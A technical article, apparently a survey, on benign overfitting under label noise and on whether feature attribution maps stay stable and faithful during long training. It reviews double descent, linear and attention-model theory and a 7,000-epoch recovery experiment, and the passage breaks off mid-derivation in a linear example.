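# Benign overfitting and the stability of feature attributions during training

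## Background: exact fits to training data, and attribution maps

Benign overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits its training data exactly, including wrong labels, and still predicts well on new data. Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a DNA base) mattered. Together, the scores make up an attribution map. Research on benign overfitting is mostly about test performance, and it leaves open whether such a model's attribution maps are good and whether they stay stable when training continues after the model has fitted its data.

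### Fitting the data

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels of the training examples. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters on a small batch of examples, then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, often at the end of an epoch, so that researchers can later examine the model as it was at that point. Test error is the share of examples held out of training that the model gets wrong.

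Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and it is a coarser measure than training loss. A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ for each example, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class. With two classes, $p = 0.6$ is enough for a correct classification, but the loss is still 0.51, and it falls to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The loss would be zero only at $p = 1$, which no finite logits produce, so a network can reach zero training error but can only approach zero cross-entropy loss.

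Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, used "terminal phase" for the part of training after the training error reaches zero, while the loss is still falling. They counted it as starting at 99.9% training accuracy on most of their datasets and at 99.6% on ImageNet. They did not require 100% because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that sometimes prevent a complete fit.

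Random errors of this sort are called label noise. They occur naturally, and experimenters also add them by replacing a known share of the labels. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noisy ones. In regression, where labels are numbers, this means each training prediction equals its label and the squared loss is zero. In classification, interpolation normally means zero training error.

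Large neural networks can fit almost any training data exactly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in a standard dataset. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, but test error was necessarily high because random labels contain no pattern to learn. With the original labels, the same networks had low error on both training and test data. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence either way about whether a network has learned something general.

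The interesting case lies in between, where most labels are right and some are wrong. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, gave it its name and studied it in a simple setting. Take $n$ examples with $d > n$ features each, stack the inputs in a matrix $X$, and let the labels be $y = Xw^* + \xi$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights and $\xi$ is noise. Infinitely many weight vectors then satisfy $Xw = y$. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights:

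$$\hat{w} = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

Theorists care about this solution because gradient descent started from zero converges to it. Its excess risk, $\mathbb{E}[(x^\top(\hat{w} - w^*))^2]$, is the extra expected squared error on a new input compared with the true weights. Overfitting is benign when the excess risk tends to zero as the amount of training data grows. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call this the standard notion in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*. The noise remains in $\hat{w}$, but under the right conditions it is spread over many directions that hardly affect predictions.

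In experiments, what counts as "close to the best achievable" test error depends on whether the test labels are noisy. If chance flips 10% of the labels in a two-class problem, and the test labels are equally noisy, no classifier can get below 10% test error. On clean test labels, the minimum may be zero. Overfitting can also fall between harmless and ruinous. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe a "tempered" case, in which the model is roughly right everywhere but visibly worse for having fitted the noise, and a "catastrophic" case, in which it matches every training point and is wrong everywhere else.

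Not everyone accepts the term "benign overfitting". Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that "overfitting", in textbooks and in the dictionary, implies poor prediction on new data, so overfitting by definition cannot be benign. She prefers "benign interpolation", and Sterkenburg and colleagues follow her. Others use "harmless interpolation", but the older term "benign overfitting" remains common.

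Curth also points out that an exact fit to noisy labels can be harmless only at new inputs. If the training inputs come up again at test time with freshly drawn labels, any interpolating model predicts the true value plus the old noise, while the new label is the true value plus new noise. The expected squared error is therefore $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the best predictor. This seems a good reason not to mix training and held-out examples when computing attribution maps, since the training inputs are where the model reproduces the noise.

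### Attribution methods

Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the class whose prediction we want to explain, and let $x_1, \dots, x_d$ be the input features. Some software differentiates the probability instead, which matters late in training because the probability's gradient approaches zero as predictions become confident. The formulas below follow the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

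The simplest map is the input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the logit changes as feature $i$ changes. Researchers use either its signed value or its absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. These products add up to the output for a linear model with no constant term, but not in general.

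Both are purely local, and this can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, so the feature accounts for everything, yet the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input. Write $z(s) = (1-s)\,x' + s\,x$ for the point a fraction $s$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$. The score is then:

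$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z(s))\, ds$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in the example the method returns the full 0.993. However, the scores depend on the baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives each feature ½, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are valid, because each compares the point with a different baseline.

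Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional image networks, uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$. It averages the gradient of $f$ with respect to each feature map over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then forms the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Because the feature maps are coarse, the resulting attribution map marks regions rather than individual pixels.

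Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units feeding it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. In networks that use the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) and have no constant (bias) terms, this variant gives the same map as gradient times input. Agreement between the two methods in such networks is therefore not independent evidence for either map.

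SHAP borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in random order. A feature's score is the average change in output at the moment of its arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The analyst must choose what replaces the absent features, and different choices give different scores whenever features are correlated. Exact computation takes on the order of $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions estimate the scores by sampling.

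LIME also works by hiding parts of the input. It makes many copies with random parts masked, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. Because the masks are random, two LIME runs on the same model and input can give different scores.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

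Most claims about stability use a single number to measure how similar two maps are. Cosine similarity treats the maps as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$. Spearman rank correlation discards the sizes of the scores and correlates the features' ranks in the two maps, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Top-k overlap, in its Jaccard form, is the number of features in the top $k$ of both maps divided by the number in the top $k$ of at least one.

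These can give conflicting verdicts even with five features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Map B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Map C | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

A is closer to B by cosine similarity (0.92, against 0.84 for C), but closer to C by Spearman correlation (1, against 0 for B) and top-2 overlap (1, against one third for B). Feature 1 dominates the cosine similarity. Spearman correlation gives every rank equal weight, including the order of features that barely matter, and an image may have tens of thousands of those.

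Differing conventions add to the confusion. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, rescale Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1, so the unrelated rankings of A and B would score 0.5 in their benchmark. Their top-k overlap uses $k = 100$ out of 150,528 values per image, about 0.07% of the map. Their third measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local averages, variances and covariances in small windows, so it detects shifts in spatial pattern. Some researchers take absolute values before comparing maps, which can make a feature look unchanged when its influence has flipped from positive to negative.

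The choice of attribution method matters at least as much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A study of how attributions change during training has to keep the method and its baseline fixed, so that differences between methods or baselines aren't mistaken for effects of training.

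### Stable maps and faithful maps

Stability can refer to three different comparisons. One follows a single training run. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fixes a probe set $P$, a set of inputs that stays the same throughout, computes a map $A_t(x)$ for each input at every epoch $t$, and averages the change since the epoch before:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\bigl(1 - \rho(A_t(x), A_{t-1}(x))\bigr)$$

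where $\rho$ is Spearman correlation. This is epoch-to-epoch drift. Early in training it can be large for good reason. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry (2026)* has a small example, a network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from numbers indexed by the primes. Its input gradients, averaged over each class, are unstructured noise after epoch 1 and a smooth pattern by epoch 4.

Attribution maps can also differ between models trained separately on the same task, which is called retraining variation. Random initial weights and the random order of the data are enough to cause it, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations (2025)* notes.

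The remaining comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the input slightly. *Rethinking Robustness (2025)* describes attacks that search for a nearby input with the same predicted class but a very different attribution map. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use ordinary disturbances such as rotation, noise and image compression. They discard every pair of inputs whose predicted classes differ, because a map explains a specific prediction. Without that filter, up to 99% of the pairs would have involved a changed prediction. The same filter makes sense when comparing checkpoints, because a map should change if the model's prediction for the probe input has changed.

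A model can pass some of these tests and fail another. In a linear model, the input gradient is the weight vector, which is the same for every input, so input sensitivity is zero. Drift is also zero once training has converged. But when there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and gradient descent from different random starting points will generally end at different ones, so retraining variation is not zero.

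None of the three implies faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model uses. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable in every sense but would explain nothing about the model. Some real methods come close to this. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that suppresses negative signals on the way back through the network. Sarpong and Commey report Adebayo and colleagues' finding that its maps looked much the same after a trained network's weights were replaced with random values. Drift can also be low because training schedules often shrink the step size towards zero, and when the parameters hardly change, neither do the maps, whether or not they are faithful. Conversely, if a model shifts its reliance from one feature to another between epochs, a faithful method's map should change.

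A faithful map describes the model, which may be a poor guide to whatever produced the data. Suppose $x_2$ equals $x_1$ throughout the training set, but the label is produced from $x_1$ alone, as $2x_1$. The minimum-norm interpolator gives both features a weight of 1. It predicts perfectly as long as $x_2 = x_1$, and its input gradient, $(1, 1)$, accurately describes the model. Gradient descent from zero finds the same weights every time, so the map is also stable across retraining. But the map is wrong about how the label is produced, since changing $x_2$ alone would not change the label. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that most attribution methods compute associations, which are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Label noise can cause a similar mismatch without duplicated features, because a model that has fitted wrong labels encodes the errors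 in its weights, and a faithful map may show them.

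## When test performance survives an exact fit to noisy data

### Random labels and double descent

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues fitted networks to random labels and also to training sets in which only some of the labels were wrong. Standard image networks reached essentially zero cross-entropy loss on the partly corrupted sets and still predicted fairly well on new images. Bartlett and colleagues took this result as the puzzle to explain theoretically. Statistics textbooks had taught the opposite, and Bartlett and colleagues quote one that describes interpolating fits as "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

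In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that as a model grows, its test error falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern they called double descent. The textbook expectation was a U-shaped curve, with error falling while the model is too simple for the task and rising once it is flexible enough to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit all its training data, and models well beyond that size do better. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trace the observation to work by Vallet and colleagues on minimum-norm linear regression in 1989.

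OpenAI's *Deep Double Descent* gives an intuition for the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, so making it fit even a few wrong labels distorts it everywhere. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training can find one that is wrong only near the mislabelled examples.

Label noise makes the peak in test error much easier to see. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, trained two-layer networks of increasing size on 4,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Test error kept falling past the threshold when they added no noise, but a peak appeared when they randomised 10% or 20% of the labels. For five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the peak appeared even without added noise.

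Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can also fall, rise and fall again within one training run, while the model's size stays fixed. This is called epoch-wise double descent, and it matters when choosing a checkpoint because the best model may come early or very late. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) averaged ten runs for each combination of network width and noise level. They did not see epoch-wise double descent at any width with less than 2.5% added noise. In wide networks with roughly 2.5% to 7.5% noise, it occurred, and test error was lowest at the very end of training.

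### How a linear model absorbs label noise

Bartlett and colleagues worked out exactly when an interpolating model can get away with fitting noise, for the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along its principal directions. The theorem uses two effective ranks, both of which count the directions left over after the first $k$. Let $V_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ be the total variance in those directions, and let $Q_k = \lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots$ be the sum of their squared variances. The two ranks are then

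$$r_k = V_k / \lambda_{k+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_k = V_k^2 / Q_k$$

If there are $N$ remaining directions, all with the same variance, both ranks equal $N$. If a few directions dominate, both ranks are smaller. In every case, $r_k$ is at most $R_k$.

The first rank decides where the important directions end. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant. The second rank then determines the cost of the noise. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds this much to the expected excess risk:

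$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

Both fractions must be small. The total variance divided by the largest single variance, $r_0$, must also be small compared with $n$, or the interpolator distorts the true weights even without noise. If $k^*$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$, or no such $k^*$ exists, the excess risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$ and overfitting is not benign.

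The first fraction is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples. The second comes from the low-variance directions. Suppose there are $N$ of them, each with a tiny variance $\varepsilon$, and let $u_i$ be the part of training input $i$ that lies in them. Its squared length is about $N\varepsilon$. The parts from two different inputs are almost perpendicular, because their inner product is a sum of $N$ random terms that mostly cancel, leaving a total of size $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. The model can therefore fit the label noise $\xi_i$ on example $i$ by adding $\xi_i u_i/(N\varepsilon)$ to its weights, which hardly affects its prediction on any other input. On a new input, the prediction shifts by roughly $\xi_i/\sqrt{N}$, with random sign, and $n$ such shifts add up to a variance of $n\sigma^2/N$, which is the second fraction.

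With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001, $r_0 = 20$ and the noise term is $0.01 + 0.001$, or about 1% of the noise variance before the constants. With only 1,000 small directions instead of a million, the model can still fit every example exactly, but $n/N = 1$ and the noise term is no longer small. This is the double descent peak again, since the model has barely more weights than examples.

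So benign overfitting requires many more unimportant directions than training examples. Noise stored in those directions doesn't harm predictions, but it can distort an attribution map, as the numerical example in the next section shows.

Even in linear regression, benign overfitting can depend on narrow conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that for infinite-dimensional data with a fixed covariance whose eigenvalues are proportional to $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is above 1. It is much more common when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. They also warn against applying their theorem to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in a certain feature space, but those features violate the theorem's assumption that the inputs are linear combinations of independent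 components.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The distinction between benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting comes from Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They define it by what happens to the test error as the training set grows without limit. Write $R^*$ for the lowest achievable test error:

| | Regression: squared test error tends to | Classification with $K$ classes: test error tends to | Example |
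|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R^*$ | $R^*$ | Kernel smoothing with a singular kernel |
| Tempered | a finite value above $R^*$ | a value between $R^*$ and $1 - 1/K$ | The nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | infinity | $1 - 1/K$, as for random guessing | Gaussian kernel regression without regularisation |

Kernel smoothing predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, giving more weight to nearby examples. If an example's weight grows to infinity as the input approaches it, the prediction passes through every training label exactly. A wrong label produces a spike so narrow that new inputs almost never land on it.

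The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example. In regression, its prediction includes that label's noise, so at new inputs its excess squared error tends to $\sigma^2$ and its total error to $2\sigma^2$. Any interpolator has the same total error when tested on its own training inputs with fresh labels.

Kernel regression, the third example, fits a smooth function built from similarities to the training inputs. It is equivalent to linear regression in a large space of features, so the eigenvalues also matter here. Mallinar and colleagues found that if the eigenvalues decay as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the test error of an interpolating fit tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, which is tempered. Faster decay than any such power is catastrophic, and slower decay is apparently benign. For the Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so the excess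 error is about 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 1% in a hundred. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations closely match it. Adding a fixed amount of regularisation, which stops the model from fitting its training data exactly, makes all these kernels benign.

In their experiments, neural networks trained to interpolation showed tempered overfitting. One set of experiments trained a wide residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with varying shares of flipped labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not remove the difference. Across their classification tasks, the relation approached a straight line with a slope of one, so flipping 10% of the labels eventually lowers test accuracy by about ten percentage points. A nearest-neighbour rule would do about the same on clean test labels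 if the classes were well separated, since one neighbour in ten would carry the wrong label.

When networks were trained to distinguish two kinds of digit in photographs of house numbers, stopping at the best moment brought test error towards zero as the amount of data grew, despite considerable label noise. Test error did not approach zero when the same networks were trained to interpolation.

A small regression experiment shows the transition within a single run. The true function was the constant 1, and the training labels had noise of variance 1. The network quickly reached nearly the best possible test error. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, the network could reduce that error further only by fitting noise, and its test error rose until it levelled off.

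This makes it hard to call large networks benign without qualification. However, the theorems and the experiments consider different limits. Most proofs of benign overfitting let the input dimension grow at least as fast as the number of examples, while Mallinar and colleagues fix the task and add data. The number of pixels per image stays fixed as an image dataset grows, so their setup seems closer to practice.

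### Theorems for attention, atypical examples and smooth functions

Newer theory has moved beyond linear models. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified version of the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Each input is a short set of vectors called tokens. One token carries the signal, a fixed vector for each of the two classes, and the others are random noise unrelated to the class. The model gives each token an attention weight, with the weights summing to one, and classifies the weighted average of the tokens. A share $\eta$ of the training labels is flipped.

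With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, they proved that two large steps of gradient descent are enough for benign overfitting. The model then classifies every training example as labelled, flipped ones included, and its error on clean test data tends to zero as $n$ and $d$ grow. The conditions are demanding:

- The dimension $d$ must be at least a large constant times $n^2\log n$, with further factors that grow as $\eta$ shrinks.
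- The flipped share $\eta$ must be below a small constant.
- The signal token's length, divided by that of a noise token, must be at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- The number of tokens per input must not grow with $n$.

The mechanism resembles the linear one. In such high dimensions the noise tokens of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can memorise each example along a separate direction. After the first step the model classifies the clean examples correctly and those with flipped labels wrongly. The flipped examples now have the largest losses and dominate the second step, which increases the weight on their noise tokens. In a simulation with 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions and 5% flipped labels, this sequence took two steps, as predicted. With a smaller step size, the same sequence took about 150 steps.

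The theorem also bounds the attention weights, which is directly relevant to explanations. With two tokens per input, at least 97% of the attention on a mislabelled training example goes to the noise token. On a clean training example, the theorem guarantees the signal token only about half of the attention, and the model doesn't have to ignore the noise to classify correctly.

Magen and colleagues obtained a similar benign result for the interpolator that separates the classes with the largest margin for a given size of the weights. They also showed that the signal condition is necessary for this interpolator. If the signal-to-noise ratio is below a small constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, the model still fits all its training labels but misclassifies at least one in sixteen clean test examples, however large the training set is.

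In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) use "noise" differently, to mean variation between inputs of the same class, such as the odd way one person writes a 7. All the labels are correct. Each input has two patches, one with a fixed feature for its class and one with random variation whose correlations differ between classes. They study whether memorising this variation helps or hurts a two-layer convolutional network.

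Two quantities decide the outcome. Let $|S_k|$ be the number of training examples in class $k$, $u_k$ its feature, and $A_k$ the matrix that shapes its random variation. The comparison of class $k$ with another class $j$ involves

$$\frac{|S_k|^2\,\|u_k\|^4}{|S_j|\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|S_k|\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{|S_j|\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The first is a signal-to-noise ratio. When it is large for every other class, the network classifies class $k$ well by its feature. The second compares how far the variation within class $k$ overlaps with itself and with the variation in class $j$. When it is large, the network also classifies atypical members of the class well, because the details it memorised from some of them recur in others. When both are small, test error stays above a constant.

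The second ratio shrinks as class $j$ grows, so adding data to one class can make the guarantee worse for atypical members of another.

The proof assumes a network with many more neurons than training examples, but the pattern seems to hold more broadly. In simulations with 500 examples and only 100 neurons per class, accuracy was close to the best possible even when the class feature had almost vanished, as long as the second ratio was high. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and Chen scored each image by its effect on the covariance of its class. Removing high-scoring images, which looked atypical, reduced test accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones.

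This is not benign overfitting in the sense of fitting wrong labels. Magen and colleagues argue that label noise is essential to the question, since without it an exact fit need not conflict with good predictions. But the result still makes attribution maps harder to interpret. If a map highlights an incidental detail of an image, the model may have memorised a useless detail, or it may have found one that helps with unusual cases.

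The strongest result in the other direction comes from *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a preference for smooth functions is not enough to make overfitting benign when the input dimension $d$ is fixed. This limits a popular explanation of benign overfitting, that training prefers simple functions and the simplest function through noisy data is good enough. A Sobolev space $W^{k,p}$ contains functions whose derivatives up to order $k$ are not too large on average, with $p$ setting how heavily the average counts extreme values. Its norm measures roughness. The result covers every function that interpolates noisy data and whose norm is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest possible.

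With high probability, all of these functions have an excess test loss of at least

$$C\,\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the number of examples. The theorem covers smoothness orders $k$ between $d/p$ and $1.5\,d/p$, and inputs spread over a bounded region with no empty areas and no extreme concentrations.

In fixed dimension $d$, $n$ examples lie at a typical distance of $n^{-1/d}$ from their neighbours. A smooth function that exactly fits a badly mislabelled example can't return to the true value immediately, so it is wrong throughout a ball around that example. The ball's radius is proportional to the distance between neighbours, so its volume is proportional to $1/n$. A fixed fraction of the $n$ examples is badly mislabelled, so the balls together fill a fixed fraction of the space, however large $n$ is.

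Rougher interpolators can avoid this loss. In three dimensions with $k = p = 2$, the exponent is −6, so allowing twice the minimum norm lowers the guaranteed loss 64-fold. This fits with the singular kernel in the taxonomy, which is benign because its spikes are extremely sharp. Those spikes are also a concern for anyone who wants to explain the model, since the function has enormous gradients close to them.

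The opposing theorems are compatible because they apply to different input dimensions. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result by Kornowski and colleagues that when two-layer networks learn a constant label with random flips, overfitting is benign if the input dimension $d$ is at least of order $n^2\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and tempered if $d = 1$. What happens between these dimensions is mostly an open question. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images, so $n^2\log n$ is about 27 billion. Constants aside, no ordinary image dataset comes near the condition these proofs require, so one has to measure whether a given network overfits benignly.

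### A recovery after 7,000 epochs

Kubo and colleagues made such a measurement over an unusually long training run. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a wrong label with probability 30% and trained three fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The largest had six hidden layers and about 14.4 million weights, the middle one had four hidden layers and 9.2 million, and the smallest had two hidden layers and 3.7 million. Even the smallest had far more weights than there were training images. They used a very small step size and trained the largest network for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million.

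They tracked the loss separately on the correctly labelled images, the mislabelled images and the test set. In the largest network, training went through three phases:

1. Up to about epoch 100, the network learned the correctly labelled images and hardly fitted the wrong labels at all.
2. From there to about epoch 7,000, it fitted the wrong labels as well, and test loss rose.
3. After that, with the wrong labels already well fitted, test loss fell again until the end of training.

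The smaller networks also learned the clean images first, by epoch 100 in the middle one and epoch 300 in the smallest. By the end they fitted both clean and noisy images about as well as the largest did. But their test loss didn't recover. It stagnated in the middle network and rose in the smallest, even with ten times as many epochs. So neither an exact fit to noisy data nor having many more weights than examples is enough for good test performance.

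Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, using the term more loosely than the theorems do. They plot test accuracy but quote no values for it, and they use test loss to date the recovery. A loss that falls after epoch 7,000 need not fall below its level at epoch 100, when the network had learned the clean images and little of the noise. Stephenson and Lee found the last epoch to be the best only up to 7.5% noise, a quarter of the level in this experiment, which is a reason for caution. The early-stopping results of Mallinar and colleagues also favour the earlier checkpoint. The experiment is therefore good evidence that test performance can recover after the network has fitted the noise, but much weaker evidence that continuing to train is better than stopping.

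To find out how one network can fit both correct and incorrect labels, Kubo and colleagues compared hidden-layer activations for the two groups of images within each class. Of the images that show frogs, for example, about 70% have the label "frog" and the rest have some other label. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each group, computed the cosine similarity between the two averages, and then averaged the result over all ten classes. A value near 1 means the layer responds to the two groups in the same way.

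The similarity fell during training, most of all in the layers closest to the output. The separation began when the loss on the mislabelled images started to drop steeply, around epoch 1,000 in the two larger networks and epoch 30,000 in the smallest. The early layers continued to process frogs in much the same way, while the later layers came to separate the frogs with wrong labels from the rest.

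In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images had activations close to those of clean training images and distinct from those of mislabelled ones. The activations of wrongly classified test images were closer to those of mislabelled training images. Kubo and colleagues conclude that the network develops separate paths, with a small part handling the general patterns and the rest memorising the exceptions.

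Some of this separation has to happen in any network that fits the data. If the network outputs "frog" for one frog and "truck" for another, their activations must diverge somewhere before the output, and the late layers are a natural place for that. A correctly classified test frog also produces the output "frog", so its late activations unsurprisingly resemble those of frogs with the right label. More importantly, the middle network separated the two groups about as well as the largest but had no recovery, so separation doesn't explain benign overfitting, though it may be necessary for it.

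Gu, Zheng and Aste had earlier found clean and noisy examples close together in the final layer of a fully connected network. Kubo and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the size of that network, which was much smaller than any of theirs. They note that the earlier study also found more separation in larger convolutional networks.

Their other candidate explanation is a single unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network. At about the epoch when test loss began to fall, the unit's activation started growing, and it eventually exceeded ten times the typical level in that layer. Its average activation depended on what the image showed, not on the label the image had been given. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the unit helps to compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, leaving more room for memorisation. The timing is suggestive, but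 similar units appeared in both smaller networks shortly before epoch one million, and neither network's test performance had recovered by the end of training. Nobody has yet shown that suppressing the unit would undo the recovery in the largest network. It is also unclear how much the timing depends on the random starting weights, because the error bars in the separation measurements cover variation between classes, not between training runs.

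### Accuracy, loss and calibration

On test data, as in training, the loss depends on the model's confidence, but the accuracy does not. Doubling every logit changes no classification, but it moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and increases the loss on each wrong answer.

Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of test examples and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.33. Multiplying all its logits by about 3.1 raises that probability to 0.999. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the loss more than doubles to 0.69, almost all of it from the 10% of examples the model gets wrong. A model that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every example would also have a loss of 0.69.

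The first version of this model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, while the second is badly overconfident. Long training tends to make a network overconfident, because after the training error reaches zero, the network can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits. Noisy labels strengthen this tendency, because the loss keeps falling only if the model also becomes confident about the wrong labels. A model can therefore keep its test accuracy through hundreds of epochs while its test loss and calibration get worse.

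For classifiers, Magen and colleagues bound the probability that the output has the wrong sign, and Xu and Chen bound the share of misclassified inputs. Neither result limits the test loss or the calibration error, so a network could satisfy both and still assign 99.9% confidence to its mistakes. Regression has no such gap because squared error measures the size of every deviation, which may partly explain why benign overfitting seems harder to obtain there.

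The difference also affects how to interpret the recovery in Kubo and colleagues' largest network. Test loss can fall because the network makes fewer mistakes or because it makes the same mistakes with less confidence.

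## How a model can predict well and still have a noisy attribution map

The label noise that a linear model stores in low-variance directions hardly affects its predictions, because inputs vary little along them. But the model's input gradient is its weight vector, so the noise appears there at full size.

### A linear model with one useful feature

Suppose there are $n = 100$ training examples. Each has one useful feature, with variance 1 and true weight 1, and $N = 10{,}000$ irrelevant features, each with variance 0.001 and true weight 0. All features are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. The label is the useful feature plus noise of variance 1. Barzilai and Shamir divide features the same way in their general theory, into a small "signal block" that ideally carries the true weights and a large "noise-fitting block" that fits the errors.

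Let $s$ be the column of 100 useful-feature values and $U$ the $100 \times 10{,}000$ matrix of irrelevant ones. The labels are $y = s + \xi$, and

$$XX^\top = ss^\top + UU^\top \approx ss^\top + 10\,I$$

Each diagonal entry of $UU^\top$ is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 0.001, so it is close to 10. The other entries are about 0.1 in size. The eigenvalues of $UU^\top$ lie roughly between 8 and 12, and treating them all as 10 changes the results below by about 1%.

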